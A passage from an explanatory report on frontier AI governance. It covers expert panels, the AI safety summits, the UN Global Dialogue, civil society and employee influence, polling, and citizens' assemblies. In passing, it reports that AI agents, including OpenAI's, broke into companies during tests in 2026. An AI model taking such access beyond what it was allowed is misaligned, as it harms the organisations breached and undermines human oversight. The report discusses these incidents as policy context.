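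A seat on the panel puts an academic who believes a model is dangerous in a much stronger position than advising OpenAI or writing a chapter of an international report. The panel's alerts go to a body that can restrict a model, and the developer has no say in who sits on the panel. But the experts need evidence for their suspicions, and they may have to rely on public research until the Commission agrees to ask for more. Researchers outside the panel who can test models freely could therefore be an important source of its alerts.

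One objection to these panels is that they favour technical fields. The AI Act requires "scientific or technical expertise in the field of AI", and the International AI Safety Report concentrates on what models can do, what could go wrong and how to manage it. Computer scientists are well suited to those questions, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept, or on whether a hospital could keep treating patients after an attack.

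The UN panel is somewhat broader and includes the journalist Maria Ressa. The case for a more varied membership is strongest for panels that decide which risks deserve attention. It is weaker for an alert about a specific model, where the experts mainly need to know whether the technical evidence is sound. The EU panel does some of both kinds of work, because it also advises the AI Office on how to assess and classify models. A specialist in hospital emergencies could help with that advice even if she had never tested a model, but the panel's entry requirement would probably keep her out.

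## What influence do civil society groups, affected communities and company employees have?

The EU panel's entry rules would probably exclude the specialist in hospital emergencies, but she could still be heard through a doctors' union or a patients' association. Both are part of civil society, the organised groups outside government and business. The patients are an affected community, meaning people who bear a system's harms whether or not they use it or belong to any group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give civil society groups no role in their frameworks, so these groups have looked for influence elsewhere, mainly at international meetings.

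### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) had set the summit's subject, the risks of frontier AI, two months earlier. Matt Clifford, one of the planners, expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

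The UK government's official list of attending organisations, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has more entries under "academia and civil society" (46) than under industry (40), governments other than the host (27) or international bodies (seven). But the category is loose. Seventeen of the 46 entries are universities or parts of universities, with Oxford appearing three times, and the category also includes a British state research agency and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The list includes no trade union or patients' association. Half of the industry entries had their headquarters in the United States, as UKTN pointed out in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

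More than 100 civil society organisations protested about the 2023 AI Summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) gives their main complaint, that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, helped to coordinate the letter, and Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* quotes one of its leaders as saying that unions had been "denied proper representation". The government told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed the summit's declaration. The universities, companies and campaign groups that attended had no vote on it.

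Only companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which ask them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. For the Paris summit in February 2025, the French organisers set up a steering committee and working groups with members from several sectors. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the groups' impact as variable and notes that access to the main summit was restricted.

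India went further in February 2026. Its government set up working groups and expert groups before the New Delhi summit, put civil society sessions on the main programme and let the general public in. One side event brought together more than 400 academics, campaigners, officials and company staff. But the organisers did not let civil society attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

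### More seats, but how much more influence?

Hickok and colleagues conclude that the summits have a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups get more and more invitations to speak on panels but have hardly any part in setting the agenda or making decisions. They blame the way the summits are run, with no permanent secretariat, each host starting afresh, and nobody checking afterwards whether governments and companies kept their promises. A group that wins a concession from one host may therefore have to win it again from the next.

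The declarations partly support this. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which formally endorses involving many kinds of stakeholder. According to Hickok and colleagues, it doesn't address human rights or include a way to track its voluntary commitments. Civil society groups have repeatedly asked for both.

Later summits moved in the direction that critics of the Bletchley summit wanted. In a 2023 letter published by UNI Global Union, an international union federation, the critics called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. In Paris, governments signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and in New Delhi they emphasised access to the technology and support for local innovation.

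Campaigners were probably only partly responsible for the change. Host governments and companies with products to sell also wanted to talk about investment and access. Park (2025), in *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI*, describes a strong call in Paris to loosen regulation, which the unions had not asked for in 2023. Civil society may have helped to change the topic without gaining much control over what governments did about it.

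Hickok and colleagues organised the side event in New Delhi and run a project that promotes this kind of participation, which gives them a close view but also a stake in the question. A better test would be to follow particular proposals from a group's submission to the final text, and compare them with proposals that no government shared. Outsiders can't do that for the summits because no record of drafts has been published.

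### Geneva: a seat for everyone and nothing to negotiate

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Sources disagree about how many people came. The UN's *FAQ* gives over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 "stakeholder entities". EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) attributes a figure of 2,200 to the Dialogue's co-chairs. The figures may measure different things, such as registrations and attendance. Even the lowest is more than 20 times the attendance Clifford expected at Bletchley.

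People from outside government also had better roles. A government and a non-government representative jointly chaired each of the four thematic discussions. Five UN officials gave the opening speeches, but on the second day a speaker from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society organisations, gave a keynote in the session that drew the discussions together (APC, 2026).

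The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary in their own names and released it on 8 September. Because there was no negotiated text, governments could not take over the drafting at the end, which is a familiar disappointment for civil society. But it also meant that nobody, including governments, won a commitment in the summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says any universal process faces this difficulty, because including everyone gives the process legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

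The 1,532 written submissions that organisers received before the Geneva meeting allow a rough test of influence. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first.

The UN lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging. Capacity building features prominently in two of them, the third is human rights, especially the protection of children, and the fourth is international cooperation. Safety has no area of its own, although it was one of the meeting's four themes. Capacity building, the governments' first choice, therefore did better than everyone else's first choice. This is weak evidence that governments had more influence than the other groups, because people don't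 necessarily agree most on what they think is most important, and countries may simply have disagreed more about safety.

### Four speakers at the Security Council

The UN Security Council discussed the dangers of AI on 23 September 2026. A former OECD chief of staff complained in IPS Journal that no women and no one from civil society spoke. According to the article, apart from the representatives of member states, Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry, and no one spoke from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

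The speaker list supports the claim about Bengio. The day before the meeting, *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) named four briefers: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. A Reuters report published afterwards in Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, names the same four. It doesn't rule out another speaker, such as a UN official, but mentions none.

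Bengio, an academic who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, attended the Security Council briefing as an expert and did not represent the people at risk. Delangue came closest to being an affected party, because OpenAI's agents had broken into his company in July. He asked for stronger standards on disclosing incidents and warned of an "asymmetry of power" between a few companies and everyone else, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). But his company is an unusual victim because it also builds AI, and a hospital manager, for example, would have described a different kind of damage.

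Altman told the council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, took a similar view, saying that governments could not leave it to the technology industry to keep people safe. Nobody at the meeting seems to have defended leaving the decisions to companies, yet three of the four people invited to brief the council came from them.

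The council had a reason to invite executives to answer questions, because they know things about their models that governments don't. That doesn't explain why the council invited nobody to speak for people outside the industry. The IPS Journal article suggests an obvious candidate, Maria Ressa, the scientific panel's other co-chair.

### What counts as a safety problem?

Disagreement about who should have a say is partly disagreement about which risks to discuss. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a biological attack. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system among particular people, as when credit scoring shuts informal workers out of finance or an automated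 welfare system offers no way to appeal.

Her central claim is that the same model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm elsewhere because the surroundings are different. She cites the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, which described machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A test in English would not reveal that error. The government institutes that test models rarely cover the languages where such errors occur, and few of these institutes are in the Global South.

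Orembo also argues that safety policies make many assumptions about the country they operate in. For example, a company's transparency report is useful only if the country has journalists, courts and a data protection authority that can act on it.

Others argue that frameworks should stay narrow so that extreme risks get enough attention. Amodei told the Security Council that misuse and loss of control were grave enough to belong there, and recommended narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said loss of control fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". The same reasoning applies to a company's framework. A developer has a limited number of people who can test a model before release, and if they must also assess its effects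 on lending, hiring and welfare, they will have less time to find out whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

Events have strengthened this argument since 2023. When the unions and campaign groups dismissed existential risks as speculation, no AI agent had broken into a company during a test, but by September 2026 several had. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but critics can no longer call loss of control purely theoretical.

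The table shows what each side would change in a developer's framework. Orembo and Amodei propose some of these changes, and the others follow from their reasoning.

| Part of the framework | To cover deployment harms | To concentrate on extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Add discrimination, exclusion, surveillance and failures in neglected languages | Keep weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control; leave everyday harms to other laws and policies |
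| Tests | Add African languages and realistic local conditions | Add common standards for testing misuse and loss of control |
| Evidence | Add findings from local researchers and civil society groups | Add international reports of serious safety incidents |
| Assumptions | Remove the assumption that local institutions will act on what companies disclose | Remove little, since the worst harms would cross borders anyway |

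The two sides have more in common than the table suggests. Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate and doesn't propose dropping them. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that after Geneva, a group of civil society coalitions asked for "red lines" that included bans on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, as well as on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

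They disagree most about what should happen to the harms a framework leaves out. A narrow framework does little damage if other laws deal with those harms. Orembo replies that in many countries those laws are weak or unenforced. She is probably right, but a policy written in California can't strengthen Kenya's data protection authority. Her proposed regional safety institute under the African Union, which would pool scarce expertise and test imported models, seems a better remedy than adding welfare and credit scoring to every developer's framework.

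Language, by contrast, belongs even in a narrow framework. A filter that blocks a request for help with a pathogen in English but lets it through in Hausa fails at the one thing everybody agrees it should do. Testing safeguards in neglected languages would therefore serve both sides.

Several frameworks and laws set a harm threshold of about 50 deaths from a single incident. A model that mistranslates prescriptions might kill one patient at a time in hundreds of clinics and never reach that threshold, even if the total were far higher. A developer could keep its focus on severe harm and still count deaths with a common cause together. This would be a modest change in wording, but someone in those clinics would have to notice the deaths and report them.

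### Why employees matter

Policies seldom call employees stakeholders. Companies treat them as part of the organisation, and legislators mostly protect them as whistleblowers. But they have two advantages over almost every outsider. Some, including the 200 or more at Anthropic who receive the complete Risk Report, see the unredacted evidence. They can also refuse to do the work, and a developer can't easily replace people who know how to train a frontier model.

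Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote an open letter in 2024 asking the companies not to forbid criticism over risks. The Hill reported that they described themselves as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" while government oversight was lacking. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies that might be at fault.

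The best evidence of the second advantage comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. No regulator or campaign group has reversed a decision at a frontier developer so quickly. But employees can't be relied on to take the public's side. In this case they defeated the body that was supposed to oversee the chief executive, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

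Employees can also coordinate across rival firms, which executives find difficult. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War. The signatories wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They hoped to defeat this tactic by showing each workforce where the other stood.

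### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group of employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It launched with 1,134 signatories from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), akrolsmir, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list that day and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Two days later, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) put the total above 1,200.

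The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Their main worry was that AI systems would speed up AI research until people could no longer understand or control the results. They wanted governments to have a way of slowing this down before they needed it, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

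Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Meta's leaders were divided. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival laboratories for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

The Next Web sets out critics' three objections to the letter, including that China wouldn't wait for American companies and that large companies might want rules that keep smaller competitors out. The signatories partly accepted the first. They acknowledged that no company or country would slow down alone, which is why they asked for an international effort. The second is possible, but the letter contained no detailed rules to judge, and it would be fairer to apply the objection to whatever proposals follow.

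The third came from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the people in charge, "It is their company. They could just stop." This objection is much stronger against chief executives than against ordinary engineers, who can stop only their own work. It became stronger in September, when Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe. If Anthropic can do that, competition constrains it less than the letter implied, although one company slowing down would not slow the others.

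Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, Axios reported. That makes it hard to treat the letter as independent evidence of what employees think. In 2024, 13 people signed a letter that made demands of their employers. In 2026, more than 1,100 signed one that made demands of the government, with support from two of the employers. Employees may have become more worried, but signing had also become much safer. Even so, almost a quarter of the 2026 signatories stayed anonymous.

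The signatories wrote that "industry, government, and society at large" may need the option to buy time (quoted in Reece, 2026). However, they addressed their request to the US government, and "society at large" had no part in deciding when to use that option. The government's response was discouraging. In September, President Trump told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser opposed a global regulator. The United States and China did discuss a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it would share information about accidents without giving either country a way to slow development.

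### Money, deadlines and secrecy

Outside groups also face more ordinary obstacles, such as the cost of attending a meeting in Geneva. The UN's fund for participants from developing countries relied on voluntary contributions, and the UN lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. The Dialogue's secretariat chose who received the help. The selection may have been fair, but groups that depend on the organisers for travel funding have some reason to avoid criticising them.

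Timing also makes it harder to take part. Written submissions were due on 30 April, more than two months before the meeting, so a group that heard about the Dialogue in May could contribute only by attending in person. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* warns that deadlines may vary between sessions and that taking part in one doesn't guarantee a place at the next. The civil society coalitions asked for speakers to get at least two weeks' notice and help with visas. Two weeks is very little time for someone who needs a visa, as some participants will for the 2027 Dialogue in New York.

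Secrecy is the harder problem. A patients' association can comment on a published framework, but it can't read an unredacted risk report or the incident reports that companies send to American states. Even with those documents, it would need someone who could tell a good evaluation from a misleading one. Developers, government institutes and organisations such as METR compete for those people, and most charities can't match their salaries. Groups could share a few technical staff, much as Orembo suggests for African governments. They would need less technical help with questions about how much risk is acceptable, because a patients' association, for example, already knows what happens when a hospital loses its records.

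Consultation can also waste people's time. Park, who works on public participation at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, warns that companies can exploit the intellectual labour of marginalised communities, and that participants may find their advice had no effect on the result. Without people who press for fairness, she adds, engagement can become "ethics-washing", which makes a harmful product look respectable. A company could reduce that danger by paying participants and publishing its reasons for rejecting their advice. It would still have to choose between participants' views, because stakeholders, Park notes, are as likely to disagree as to agree.

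### Whom does an organisation represent?

A trade union can show whom it represents fairly easily, because its members pay subscriptions and can vote out its leaders. A think tank or campaign group often can't. It may have a few large donors and a board that appoints its own members, and the people it speaks about may never have heard of it. The same doubt applies to the 100 organisations that signed the Bletchley letter and to the coalitions in Geneva, so the number of organisations doesn't show how many people they represent.

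Governments sometimes use this doubt as a reason to listen only to each other, because each can claim to represent everyone in its country. Events in Geneva showed a weakness in that claim. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. Yet coalitions with many members from those countries put human rights at the centre of their recommendations. A Kenyan patient whom neither side consulted might want both better access to AI, as the governments do, and a right to challenge a machine's decision, as the campaigners do.

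A group doesn't always need to represent people to be useful. The organisation that first notices a translation system confusing two medicines should be heard for what it knows, as should a security researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital's software. Representation matters more when a group claims to speak for patients on how much risk they would accept. The group should then explain how it learned their views, who funds it, and whether the patients could make it change its position. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, is one way to ask the patients' fellow citizens directly.

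## Can the general public be given a say in frontier AI safety?

Most people don't belong to a patients' association or campaign group, and will never work for an AI developer. Pollsters can find out what they want by asking a large sample short questions, or organisers can bring together a smaller group, give them time to learn about the subject, and ask for their considered view. Companies and governments have tried both methods with AI. They have mostly used the second to ask how a chatbot should behave, and rarely to ask how much risk people would accept.

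### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The most quoted result comes from a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 American adults, conducted between 24 and 27 September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. The margin of error was 3.5 points, far too small to explain the gap (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026).

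*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause. The 63% is hard to interpret because the pause, as Austin describes it, would cover both AI development and the building of data centres. Data centres are unpopular partly because of noise and electricity prices, and 72% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll would oppose one in their community. Some people who favoured the pause may therefore have been more concerned about data centres than about AI models.

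Support for stopping AI development appears much lower when people can choose to slow it down instead. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov surveyed the week before wanted to stop AI completely.

Three other polls asked about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers the network's own.

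| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults, 24–27 September 2026 | What should US companies do about the pace of development? | 47% slow down; 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too quickly? | 64% too quickly; about 25% at the right pace; 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good; 13% bad; 32% unsure or no answer |
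| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful; 20% rapid |

A majority in all four polls supported a slower pace, but the share ranged from 55% to about 80%. Almost a third of people gave no opinion in the poll with the lowest figure, so some of those who pick "slow down" from a list may not feel strongly about it.

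Most voters already wanted to slow AI down before the break-ins of summer 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on a 2023 survey in which 72% of voters held this view and 8% wanted to speed AI up.

However, people can support a policy without caring much about it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a Democrat whom the AI industry had opposed when he ran for Congress. Voters from both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll would be more likely to back a candidate who favoured stricter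 guardrails. Both findings can be true, because a voter can prefer one candidate's stricter AI policy but choose between candidates based on the cost of living. A legislator who ignores the 86% may therefore lose few votes.

### What a poll can settle

Polls are good evidence on whether people accept the present arrangement, in which developers judge their own models, and most people don't. Of the 1,690 adults surveyed in July for Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% backed federal authority to block a risky one. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. The institute works on AI risk and has a stake in that result, but pollsters with less of a stake found much the same.

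Pollsters can also make people choose between two things they want. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of respondents put safety before innovation, and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal points out that these answers leave unclear whether safety or staying ahead of China comes first. When Reuters and Ipsos asked more directly, 73% said developing AI safely was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when warned that China might take the lead. But in a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked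 on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause.

People agree much less about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Labow's figures, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. The 86% is therefore not evidence of support for any particular regulator. Quinnipiac asked about "independent" standards, so people who want a federal licensing agency and people who would be content with a private testing firm could both have said yes.

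A poll also cannot show where to set a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if a company released the model without extra safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the risk that remains after adding safeguards is low enough for deployment.

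For the model that could help attackers break into hospital networks, the first threshold might be the ability to get into a well-defended network without expert help. Setting it requires knowledge of how such attacks work and how well a laboratory test predicts them, so a public poll would mostly collect guesses. The second threshold is how likely a fatal attack can be before the benefits of release no longer justify the risk. That depends partly on values, and members of the public have as good a claim as anyone to decide it. But a probability like "one in a million" means little to people who haven't been told what the model is good for or who would bear the harm.

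Polls can show policymakers how worried people are about a danger, but not how likely the danger is. For example, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

These polls also covered only Americans. A patient in Nairobi or São Paulo may face the same attack, and might disagree about which benefits of AI would justify the risk.

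The Frontier Model Forum itself writes that determining acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse". Several of its members have organised public discussions of AI, but not about these trade-offs.

### What companies have asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a set of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing one. In the experiment, about 1,000 Americans, who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add 1,127 statements of their own.

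Polis groups people by how they vote, which lets organisers find statements that different groups support. The researchers merged similar statements, turned those with broad support into a public constitution, and trained a model on it. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The new model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and less biased on a standard test of social stereotypes.

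The experiment showed that members of the public could shape a model without making it worse. But Anthropic kept its own constitution for the models it sold. It later added one of the experiment's principles, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, but the participants had no say in which one it chose.

OpenAI announced its "democratic inputs" programme in the same year. It gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. One team had 500 Americans talk to a chatbot about the values behind good answers to difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. OpenAI said at the start that the experiments would not bind it.

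In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank alternative answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and to explain their rankings. It compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then changed some passages and turned down other suggestions. The exercise affected company policy more directly than the grants did, but OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the responses and decided which changes to make.

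Meta used a more demanding method, the deliberative poll, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Organisers poll a representative sample, send its members balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. The difference between the two polls shows how people's views change when they know more. Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI had about 1,500 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed questions such as whether a chatbot should draw on a user's past conversations and how human it should seem. Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that the programme has since grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how to design AI.

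These exercises were all about how a model should behave. A 2023 exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project, working with OpenAI, came closer to safety policy. It asked roughly 1,000 Americans to rank statements about what it would take to make AI safe for the public. The results could help a company decide which risks to test for first, but not how much of any risk to accept.

No frontier developer appears to have asked a representative group of the public how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify stopping a release. Executives do discuss the question. Austin quotes Sam Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology".

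### Citizens' assemblies on AI

In a citizens' assembly, members chosen by lot study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends before they vote.

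During the Bletchley summit of 2023, the British organisation Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members attended public events around the summit and made recommendations, including a global governing body for AI. The governments at the summit had no obligation to reply, and 11 people are far too few to represent a country.

Rose lists more recent exercises in the United States, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, in a Washington State county, and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. Local assemblies are a good place to discuss how schools and public offices should use AI, but a county has no power to hold back a frontier model, and even a state could do so only by changing its laws.

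The clearest link between a public deliberation about AI and a binding rule comes from Taiwan. In 2024, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 people to discuss online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. They supported making platforms responsible for verifying advertisers, and the legislature passed a similar measure within months. The public's advice met little resistance because the government already wanted to act on fraud, so a recommendation to delay a profitable model would be a harder test of the public's influence.

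### A global assembly on the pace of development

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has since made a much more ambitious proposal with Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the developers and national governments.

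The argument starts from the competition between companies, which is part of a wider competition between the United States and China. Landemore compares both to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory based on a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can catch a hare alone, which is a worse but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter chases a hare only after losing faith in the others. The stag represents a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents the temporary lead that a company or country gains by racing ahead.

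Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average. A country should therefore slow down if 4*p* is greater than 3, or in other words if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Neither country has to be forced to cooperate, but each needs reassurance that the other will.

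According to Landemore, reassurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and wrote the risk thresholds they judge models against, so a rival company would have little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government would have even less. The assembly is meant to supply the credibility the evaluators lack.

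The comparison depends on how much each country values a lead. Suppose racing is worth 5 when the rival slows down, because the country that races gains a decisive advantage. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, since it is worth 5 rather than 4 if the rival slows down, and 3 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can solve it, because even a country that is certain its rival will slow down does better by racing.

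Landemore argues that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. Some American officials evidently disagree. Austin quotes one at the Federal Trade Commission as saying, "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely". An assembly might therefore do more good by changing what governments want than by reassuring them about each other.

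**Selection.** A 100-member global assembly drawn in proportion to population would have 17 or 18 members from China, about as many from India, and four from the United States. The all-affected principle requires this, but the US government would probably object to Americans holding only 4% of the seats. The nearest precedent is the Global Assembly on the climate crisis, which met online in 2021. Its organisers picked 100 locations at random, weighted by population. Local partners then recruited candidates near each location, and the 100 members were chosen from them by lottery. This shows that global selection is possible, but it would be harder to make sure that members from China, or from any country with a strong interest in the outcome, could speak freely.

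A citizens' assembly could decide what conditions must hold before companies go further, including how much risk is acceptable, but it can't sensibly decide how long a training run should last. The Frontier Model Forum raises another suitable question. Developers disagree about whether to judge a model against a fixed standard or by how much danger it adds to what rivals have already created. The second approach is easier on companies in a race, but the Forum warns that it may lead to "risk creep", in which the accepted level of danger gradually rises. Choosing between the two requires some explanation and a judgment about fairness, which members could reach in a weekend.

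Independence from governments would make an assembly on AI more credible, but would leave it unable to enforce its decisions. The Global Assembly presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had to act on it. For an assembly on AI to matter, companies or governments would have to commit in advance to act on its decisions. For example, developers could agree to have outside evaluators apply the assembly's limits instead of the companies' own.

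### Could ordinary people do it?

Many people will doubt that a randomly chosen group could understand frontier AI well enough, and the public partly shares this doubt. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought policy debates about AI should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. That is still far more weight on values than any company's framework gives them.

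Rose suggests that the public should define the values and priorities, and experts should work out how to apply them. Ireland did something similar with abortion, a subject its politicians had avoided for decades. An assembly of 99 citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners and recommended a change to the constitution, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

The division is less neat for AI, because an engineer who decides how difficult to make a hacking test also affects how much risk a company accepts. Experts would therefore need to come back to the members, explain what their proposed test might miss, and ask whether that is good enough. Experts also disagree about AI far more than doctors disagree about pregnancy. In September, the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, while other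 researchers consider the idea fanciful. Whoever chooses the witnesses could influence the result, so each side should choose some, and the members should be able to call others.

Secrecy raises a different problem. Without security checks, an assembly chosen by lottery might leak instructions for an attack, but if it excluded everyone who failed a check, it would no longer represent the public. An evaluator with full access could instead answer members' questions about the hospital model in general terms, for example by telling them how often the safeguards failed in testing. The members would have to trust the evaluator, as readers of a company's public risk report have to trust the company, but the evaluator has less reason than the company to play down the danger.

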